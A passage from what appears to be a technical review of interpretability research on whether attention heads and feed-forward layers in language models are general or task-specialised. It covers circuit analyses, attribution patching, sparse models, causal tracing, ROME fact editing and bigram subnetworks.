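|---|---|---|
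| Duplicate-token | 0 and 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2 and 4 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | 5 and 6 | Use that mark to signal the repetition in a second way |
| Inhibition | 7 and 8 | Carry the signal to the last word and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9 and 10 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
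| Negative name-mover | 10 and 11 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 9 to 11 | Take over the copying if the main name-movers are missing |

The model kept 87% of its logit difference when all the other heads were mean-ablated. The main heads in the first three groups also showed their typical attention patterns on sequences of random tokens, so their function isn't specific to names. This is roughly what the depth claim predicts for early heads.

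Surprisingly, removing all three main name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout during training made the model robust to missing parts. If so, dropout may also have created backups in the three models where pruning attention neurons was less selective than in Pythia.

We can't use the circuit to test the claim about layer types, because the circuit analysis left the feed-forward layers intact. Removing any single feed-forward layer except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the feed-forward layers after the first were removed.

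### Late heads that several tasks share

Merullo and colleagues found much the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and compared it with the circuit for a puzzle that lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits contain 32 heads in all and share 25 of them (78%). The shared heads include early heads that detect repetition, such as those in layers 6 and 9, and mover heads in layers 15 to 19 that copy the answer.

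Six of the seven heads that differ are in the middle layers. The name task uses three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 to steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. The colour task instead uses three heads in layers 11 and 12 that pass on which object the question is about. The seventh is a negative mover head in layer 19, which matters only for names. The depth claim predicts that tasks share early heads and differ in late ones. These two tasks do share early heads, but only one of the differing heads is late.

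An intervention gives better evidence of a shared mechanism than a count of shared heads. GPT-2 Medium always answers the colour puzzle with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours also fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, as expected from the name circuit. The researchers had to specify the wrong colours, so the model didn't gain a skill it could use alone. But the inhibition heads clearly influence the mover heads for colours as well as for names.

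The 78% figure is probably not typical. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour puzzle because its strategy looked similar to that of the name task, and the circuits for two other tasks overlapped much less with these. The circuit for completing a range of years with a later year had 18 components, of which four were also in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components, of which four, all late mover heads, were also in both the name and colour circuits. The earlier processing for capitals relied mostly on feed-forward layers, which the name and colour circuits hardly used.

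Mover heads therefore seem fairly general among tasks that end by copying one item to the output. They could still look specialised when compared with heads used in a task that needs no copying, so this result doesn't rule out specialised heads in late layers, such as the code head in layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

The overlap also shrinks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer for each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet half of the XL heads listed for the name task behaved the same way on the colour puzzle, although they weren't among the most important there. A larger model may have several heads that do the same job and rely on different ones in different tasks. Ablation would then make such a head look task-specific even though its function is general.

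### Estimating the swaps with gradients

Path patching needs separate runs for every head, which is too slow for comparing many tasks in larger models. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every swap at once. Write $a_c(x)$ for component $c$'s output on the original prompt, $a_c(x')$ for its output on the altered prompt, and $L$ for the log-probability of the right answer. Then

$$\text{effect}_c \approx \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}$$

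Suppose the swap would change a neuron's activation from 2 to 5, and at 2, $L$ falls by 0.4 for each unit of increase. The estimated effect is then 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. This assumes that the slope stays the same from 2 to 5, so the method can miss a component if $L$ is flat near 2 and steep closer to 5.

One improvement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Another, RelP, uses a single gradient but calculates it with modified rules, such as treating the attention weights as fixed.

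### Six tasks in five models

Merullo and colleagues compared a few tasks in one small family of models. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani made a broader comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using both gradient methods. They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging sets of ARC science questions.

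A prompt's circuit is the highest-scoring 10% of components for that prompt. A task's circuit, $S$, contains the components that appear in at least half of the circuits for its 1,000 prompts. Circuits were computed twice, first with attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as the components, then with individual feed-forward neurons.

Reuse measures how consistent a circuit is within one task. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and there are $n$ prompts,

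$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

A value of 90% means that nine tenths of a typical prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap compares tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is removed, and there are six tasks,

$$\text{Gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 50 without another task's, its gap is 10 points. A gap near zero means that a task depends on its own circuit about as much as it depends, on average, on another task's.

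| Components and method | Median reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and feed-forward layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Feed-forward neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Feed-forward neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of attention heads and whole layers are consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their tasks. In circuits of neurons, few of the important neurons recur across prompts, but removing those that do harms their own task much more than other tasks.

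The neuron circuits are also only partly task-specific. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition and reduced accuracy on the colour questions and the two science sets by 55 to 72%. Removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31%. Removing the indirect-object task's own neuron circuit left its accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in this model with features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. The gap between the effects of removing a task's own circuit and another task's was about the same, at 28.3% of the original accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons.

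Part of the contrast between the two levels comes from how much of the model each ablation removes. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuit for a typical prompt has 24 components, including at least 20 of the model's 26 feed-forward layers. Removing nearly every feed-forward layer would make a model fail at almost any task, so removing either of two such circuits would give about the same score. When circuits had only three to twelve components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. Removing the RelP circuits did only slightly more harm than removing random components of the same number and type, so these circuits may not capture much of what the tasks need.

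Neuron ablations are much gentler, since the average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 2,200 of the model's 239,616 feed-forward neurons, just under 1%. When Li and Subramani built the circuits from the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the gaps fell to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP. These gaps are still sizeable, so the gentler ablation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

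### General as a layer, specialised neuron by neuron

In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components. Fourteen are feed-forward layers, half of the model's total, and three are attention heads, out of 672. By this count, feed-forward layers are far more general than attention heads, which is the opposite of the layer-type claim.

The feed-forward layers look specialised when compared neuron by neuron. The neuron circuits of different tasks barely overlap, except for those of the two ARC sets. A whole layer can still be in every task's circuit, because each feed-forward layer in this model has 8,192 neurons, and addition may rely on one group of them while science questions rely on another. Larger components also have more ways to affect the answer, so they are more likely to reach the top 10%.

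Whether the layer-type claim holds therefore depends on which units researchers compare. Comparing attention heads with feed-forward neurons will tend to support it, while comparing heads with whole feed-forward layers will tend to count against it. The pruning experiments compared feed-forward neurons with attention neurons, which is fairer, and the feed-forward neurons were more selective in three of the four models. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits contain no attention neurons, so they can't confirm or contradict that result.

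The three shared heads give some idea of what a general head does. L4H10 is an attention sink that sends 76% of its attention from the last token to the start token. L15H18 sends 74% to the body of the prompt and picks out the tokens that matter for the task: digits in addition, truth values in Boolean logic and names in the indirect-object task. L9H21 divides its attention between the start token and the prompt, and attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. L15H18 is in the middle of the model, where we would not expect to find the most general heads if the depth claim held.

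### Why removing five heads can still be selective

Despite an apparent conflict, these results can be reconciled with those of Bair and colleagues, who removed five mathematics heads from Llama 3.1 8B and barely affected general tests. Bair and colleagues left every feed-forward layer intact and excluded heads that mattered for several tasks from their ablations. Li and Subramani removed about a tenth of all components, including the general ones. A circuit can easily contain a few specialised heads whose effect disappears once the model has also lost most of its feed-forward layers. Both results are what we would expect if each task uses many shared components and a few specialised ones.

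To look for components that specialize in one task, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into components that both tasks use and components that only one uses, keeping only those that appeared for every prompt. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared components hurt performance most, and removing the exclusive ones hurt other tasks about as much as the task that used them. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when the components exclusive to its circuit were removed, while other tasks lost 25%.

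Some of the exclusive components are probably feed-forward layers, because the addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains essentially all 28 of these layers, while the circuits for several other tasks leave some out. The effect therefore may not come entirely from mathematics heads like those that Bair and colleagues found. Removing only the exclusive heads would show how much of it comes from attention.

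### How far the circuits depend on the method

EAP-IG and RelP often identify different components as important. Their scores on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits of heads and layers for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components in either circuit were in both. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

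The disagreement matters especially for the claim about depth. EAP-IG selects more of its components from early layers than RelP does, so neither method's results are good evidence of which layers contain the general components. The contrast between whole layers and neurons is better supported because it appears with both methods, although it was tested only on models with at most 4 billion parameters and on tasks that don't require long answers.

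Li and Subramani also followed circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B on about 4 trillion tokens. They used a stricter measure of reuse that counts only components that appear for at least 95% of prompts. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task, and then declined. For most of the remaining training, it was 19 to 26% on the indirect-object task and usually lower on the others. One interpretation is that the model starts with a few components that respond to almost everything and later learns to treat individual prompts differently.

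But this measures consistency within a task, not differences between tasks, so it doesn't show that components became more task-specific. The model's accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions was also near chance for most of training, so the early circuits for those tasks can't be evidence of how the model solves them.

### Circuits in models trained to be sparse

Circuits in ordinary models may overlap partly because each one is larger than it needs to be. Two groups have trained models to use fewer connections, which gives some idea of how much of a circuit is necessary.

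Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to pay attention to as few tokens as possible. They gave each connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, with a probability of being open that depends on the query and key:

$$P(\text{gate}_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a sigmoid. Training then reduced the expected number of open gates as long as the prediction loss stayed below a target. After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections, with its loss rising only from 3.48 to 3.50, and OLMo used 0.44%, with its loss rising only from 2.24 to 2.29.

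The sparse models also had smaller circuits. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter in a copying task took 61 heads in the original model and nine in the sparse one. Across tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

These numbers are a reason for caution about overlap between circuits in ordinary models. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two circuits of 61 heads chosen at random would share about 26, while two random circuits of nine would usually share one or none. Some apparently general heads may therefore be in several circuits only because the circuits are large. However, retraining could have taught the model a new way to copy, in which case the nine heads would not be the essential part of the original 61.

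In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code with nearly all weights set to zero, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Removing a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, but the model could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated.

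The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The specialised detectors are in an early feed-forward layer and the later head does a kind of copying that would be useful in many tasks, which is almost the reverse of the order in the depth claim.

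These components may not be exclusive to quotation marks, since the circuit uses only nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also found that some of the neurons had the same meaning throughout the training data, while others didn't.

Attention heads carry out the specialised steps in another circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. Gao and colleagues predicted from this description that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The model made these errors, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

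In these sparse models, a single attention neuron detects opening brackets, which is as narrow a role as many feed-forward neurons have. The sparse weights may be part of the reason. Most rotations of a head's values would fill a sparse matrix with nonzero weights, which the training rule does not allow, so the coordinates are less arbitrary than in an ordinary model. This is consistent with the suspicion that arbitrary coordinates make ordinary attention neurons look more general than they are. However, the sparse models are small, were trained only on Python, and need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability.

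### What drives a single feed-forward neuron

If a feed-forward layer contains many specialists, its neurons should each respond to different parts of the residual stream. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) tested how many earlier components a neuron depends on in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used ordinary text, whereas the circuit studies used prompts for particular tasks.

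A feed-forward neuron's input is a sum of contributions from the token's original vector, earlier feed-forward neurons and earlier attention neurons. If $w$ is the neuron's input weights, $u_s$ is the vector that component $s$ writes to the stream, and $\hat{c}_s$ is that component's activation after rescaling, they score its relevance by

$$R_s = (w \cdot u_s)^2 \, \text{Var}(\hat{c}_s)$$

A component scores highly if it writes in a direction that the neuron reads and its activation varies a lot. A dot product of 2 and a variance of 0.25 give a score of 1, while a dot product of 0.5 and a variance of 1 give a score of only 0.25.

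Knittel and Pfister kept the most relevant 5 to 10% of components for each neuron and replaced the others' contributions with their averages. This was usually enough to predict whether the neuron would be clearly active. They also applied the restriction to every feed-forward layer at once. Its advantage over simpler pruning began to fade when they kept somewhere between 10 and 5% of components in GPT-2 Small and Medium, and between 25 and 15% in Qwen.

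Neurons in the same layer can therefore respond to different selections of earlier components, which helps explain how a layer that every task needs could consist of neurons specialized for different tasks. But the study didn't compare tasks, so it doesn't show that the neurons are specialized in this way. A neuron with few inputs could still respond to something as common as a comma, and so be active in many tasks.

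The results on depth are mixed. Neurons in the first layer depend mostly on the current token, and neurons in later layers draw heavily on the layers just before their own. In the GPT-2 models, the layers that provide input to neurons throughout the rest of the network tend to be in the upper half, while lower layers mainly provide it to neighbouring layers. Qwen's neurons rely more on attention layers, especially in the early and middle parts of the model.

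In GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen, the first attention layer contributes almost nothing directly to later feed-forward neurons. Bair and colleagues found that many tasks depend on some of the same heads in the first two layers of larger Qwen and Llama models. If the larger models resemble the smaller ones, the first-layer heads in this shared group probably act mainly through other attention heads, for example by helping to set up attention sinks.

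## Tracing facts: what feed-forward layers store and attention retrieves

Facts are a useful test of the layer-type claim because each fact is relevant to so little text. A model uses the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle only when the text concerns one of them, so whatever stores that fact is highly specialised. According to a common account, feed-forward layers store facts and attention heads retrieve them, which would make feed-forward neurons the more specialised components. This account is roughly right for most of the models researchers have tested. However, some attention heads also store facts, and identifying which layer stores a given fact is harder than early work suggested.

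### Feed-forward neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether feed-forward layers work like memory lookups. They proposed that each neuron's input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and that its output weights act as a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention. For example, a key might match text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its value might promote the word "while".

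"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. The researchers chose ten neurons at random from every layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of a neuron's passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

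In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns concerned wording. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more of the patterns concerned meaning, and one neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. A test on 1,600 neurons supported this shift from wording to meaning: deleting the last token of a passage changed a neuron's activation less in the upper layers.

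Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to find the token it promotes most, then compared this token with the one that followed the passage that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, though most values in the upper layers still don't predict the next token this directly.

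The shift from wording to meaning doesn't support the depth claim, because it isn't a shift from general to specific. A neuron for text ending in "substitutes" is at least as narrow as one for television shows. Both neurons might be less narrow than they seem, because the 25 passages that activate each one most provide little evidence about its weaker responses to other text.

The neurons also work in combination. In at least 68% of examples, the token that a layer promoted most was not the one that any single neuron in it promoted most. A fact could therefore depend on many neurons, each of which also contributes to other facts. Researchers still use the key-value description, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whose title is its main finding.

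### Tracing one fact through a model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the internal states that a factual prediction depends on. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method has four steps:

1. Run the model normally and store its internal states.
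2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore one stored state, such as the output of layer 15 at the subject's last token.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, and repeat for every layer and position.

The effect of a state $h$ is

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{corrupted, } h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{corrupted})$$

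*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a similar prompt. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring a state in the corrupted run raised the probability to 0.301, that state's effect would be 0.3.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the whole residual stream at the subject's last token recovered the most at layer 15, where it regained 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

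They also restored the residual stream while keeping later feed-forward outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, so a clean signal there helps only if later feed-forward layers can process it. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not cause a similar loss.

They propose that middle feed-forward layers look up facts when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The evidence is weaker for particular layers than for the type of layer. Restoring a single layer's feed-forward or attention output has little effect, so researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once.

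### Rewriting a fact

If a feed-forward layer stores a fact, changing the layer's weights should change the fact the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with an editing method called ROME, which treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $v = Wk$. Here the key is the activations of all the layer's neurons at the subject's last token, not the input weights of one neuron.

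To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is the key for the Space Needle and $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the $C^{-1}$ term keeps the change small for other common keys.

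On 10,000 test facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did so 99.6% of the time, but was much less reliable when the question was rephrased. A successful edit is therefore fairly weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact.

### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the model gets from the subject to the answer. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", their account has three steps:

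1. Early feed-forward layers add many facts about Beats Music to the vector at the subject's last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in upper layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the subject's vector.

For the first step, they converted the subject's vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose with depth to nearly 50%. Cancelling the feed-forward updates at the subject's position in ten consecutive early layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

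For the other two steps, they blocked the prompt's last token from attending to particular words. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

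They then checked whether any single layer's update to the last token had the answer as its top token. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's update did for 68.2% of prompts, and at least one feed-forward layer's update did for 31.3%. The answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention layers weren't just copying the subject's strongest association.

### Attention heads that hold facts

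Geva and colleagues found that some attention heads contain facts themselves, rather than extracting them in a general way by using the relation to select from what the feed-forward layers provide. They multiplied each head's value and output matrices by the token vectors to see which tokens the head would promote when it read a given word. In 30.2% of successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head linked the subject directly to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the heads with the most links had hundreds each.

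This analysis is approximate because it uses the original token vectors instead of the processed ones that an attention head in an upper layer receives. Even so, the results are evidence against a strict division in which feed-forward layers store information and attention only moves it.

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined the heads more closely, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so they could calculate how much each token contributed to the answer's score through each head. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

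Subject heads extract the same kind of fact whatever the prompt asks. One such head still promoted "basketball" noticeably when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads promote many answers of the right type and pay little attention to the subject. The model gets the right answer by adding these contributions. Suppose the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, and subject heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", while relation heads add 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 4 points and the others have 2, which makes it about seven times as likely as either.

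Some of these heads are very narrow, such as L22H17, which extracts basketball but not other sports. L17H2 is broader and extracts several kinds of fact about countries. At the end of the prompt, part of the feed-forward layers' role is to promote many answers of the right type. The narrow subject heads are more specific than that, so the layer-type claim can be backwards at this position.

Attention also carries a good deal of information about the relation in newer models. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish five relations, using five examples of each and activations from three Llama 3 models and Qwen3 4B. Classifiers trained on the outputs of individual attention heads were the most accurate, at 90 to 91%. The same signals after passing through the feed-forward layer gave 88 to 91%, so the advantage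 was small.

### The dispute over location and editing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing is a good guide for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then used ROME to rewrite each one at nine layers. If tracing is a good guide, edits should work best at the layers where it found a large effect.

They found no such relationship. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts also seemed to be stored outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 16 to 20, yet editing within that range still worked.

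One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was over 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But this can't fully explain the result. When Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing and strengthening facts, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

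They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit to one can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where the model normally carries the information, and editing would show where a change is effective, so both can be informative even when they disagree. The experiments traced and edited only feed-forward layers, so they are not evidence that the facts are in attention instead.

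*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods guided by causal tracing tend to disturb similar but unrelated facts, and it selects individual neurons instead.

### Do newer models recall facts in the same way?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing experiments in 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. GPT and Llama models mostly showed the familiar pattern, with large effects in early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. In Qwen 2.5 and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large effects. The paper concludes that Qwen models rely more on early attention than on feed-forward layers to recall facts.

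Their experiments gave conflicting results on this. In one, they restored a clean state but kept the attention or feed-forward output corrupted at the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | Feed-forward kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
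| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, feed-forward layers matter far more in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route around the blocked layer. They prefer an experiment that sets the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. Zeroing early attention layers this way substantially reduced the number of related words that both Qwen and Llama 3.2 3B produced, so the difference between models doesn't simply follow model families.

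However, early attention may matter because it assembles the subject's name, rather than because it stores facts. In "Space Needle", the last token gets information about the word "Space" through attention. If attention is blocked there, the feed-forward layers may not be able to identify the subject, even if they store all the facts about it. Restoring clean attention outputs would also restore information about the name. The experiments don't separate assembling the name from storing the facts.

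Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a weaker version of the difference. They traced facts in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens and can use text on both sides. In all four, the main early effect was in feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, while attention had the largest effect at the answer's position. Qwen and the diffusion model derived from it also had a secondary effect in early attention layers. The best layers for editing the diffusion models overlapped with those identified by tracing but didn't match them exactly, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings.

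Ablation also supports a main role for feed-forward layers, though by a smaller margin. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared how strongly removing a span of layers affected factual tokens and function words. The difference was 9.9 for removing feed-forward layers, 7.1 for removing attention, and 9.8 for removing both.

### Several layers for each fact

Even if feed-forward layers hold most facts, a fact needn't be stored in a single layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that have to process a subject before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the subject's vector needed no further processing. They then gave some of the layers below it vectors for Bill Gates instead, and searched for a minimal set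 of layers that had to keep Merkel's vectors for the model to still answer "German".

They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models. On average, the subject was ready after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The minimal path usually included several layers, and in Qwen3 it skipped at least one layer in 79% of cases. For about 80% of facts in both models, the search also found a different path that worked. This path was usually longer and ended at a much later layer.

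It is unclear whether the models ever use these alternative paths in normal operation. The study also treats each layer as a whole, so it can't measure how much attention contributes. Still, it offers an explanation for the editing results, since an edit could succeed at any stage the fact has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

A weaker version of the storage claim therefore holds. Early and middle feed-forward layers supply much of a model's information about a subject, but each fact depends on several layers, and attention holds some of the information. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a theoretical study of fact storage, also treats feed-forward layers as a main store. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) found that tuning only these layers worked about as well as tuning all layers on most mathematics tests. In small models, though, attention can replace feed-forward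 layers as the store, according to *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024).

These results also count against the depth claim. Facts are among the most specialised things a model stores, yet it seems to load many of them in its early and middle layers.

### An early feed-forward layer that serves any text

Early feed-forward layers also do some of the most general work in the model. A bigram prediction uses only the current token to guess the next one, such as "York" after "New". The guess is crude, but it can be made for any text. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest part of a model that can make these predictions by itself.

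They kept the trained weights fixed and learned a mask $M$ that switches each weight on or off. Training minimised

$$\text{Loss} = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\, P_{\text{masked model}}\big) + \lambda \, \frac{\|M\|_1}{|M|}$$

The first term penalises predictions that differ from the bigram frequencies, and the second penalises the share of weights left on.

In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters, around 10 million weights were enough to approximate bigram predictions, regardless of the model's size. In Pythia 1B, the predictions of a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights, not counting the token vectors, had a correlation of 0.96 with true bigram predictions. Removing bigram subnetworks from the full models severely harmed their predictions, so these subnetworks matter for much more than bigrams.

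The first feed-forward layer contains more of the bigram subnetwork's weights than any other layer. In Pythia 1B, feed-forward layers contain 82.1% of the subnetwork and attention layers 17.9%. Most of the attention weights are in the value and output matrices, which makes sense because predicting a bigram doesn't require information from tokens before the current one.

This fits the idea that early layers are general, but not that attention is the general part. The neurons could still be narrow. For example, one might respond only to "New" and another only to "United". The layer would then be useful for all text because its neurons together cover so many tokens, much as a layer can belong to every task's circuit while its neurons specialise.

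Some of the concentration may come from the architecture rather than from what the model has learned. Chang and Bergen found the same bias towards the first feed-forward layer in randomly initialised models, although the subnetworks in those models predicted bigrams less well.

Early layers also do basic processing that every token needs, which complicates the first step of the recall account. Cancelling ten early feed-forward layers could remove facts about a subject partly by disrupting this processing, so the 88% drop is not a reliable measure of how many facts those layers store.

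### Late neurons that adjust confidence

Some late feed-forward neurons matter for text in general, not just for specialised cases. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two such kinds in the final layer. One kind, entropy neurons, makes the model more or less confident in its prediction, usually without changing which token it ranks first. Entropy neurons appear in the final layers of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

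Entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its final scores. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions have almost no effect on the output matrix $W_U$. Entropy neurons write mainly in these directions. If $x$ is the stream without the neuron's contribution, $u$ is the vector it writes and $n$ is its activation, then $W_U u$ is close to zero and

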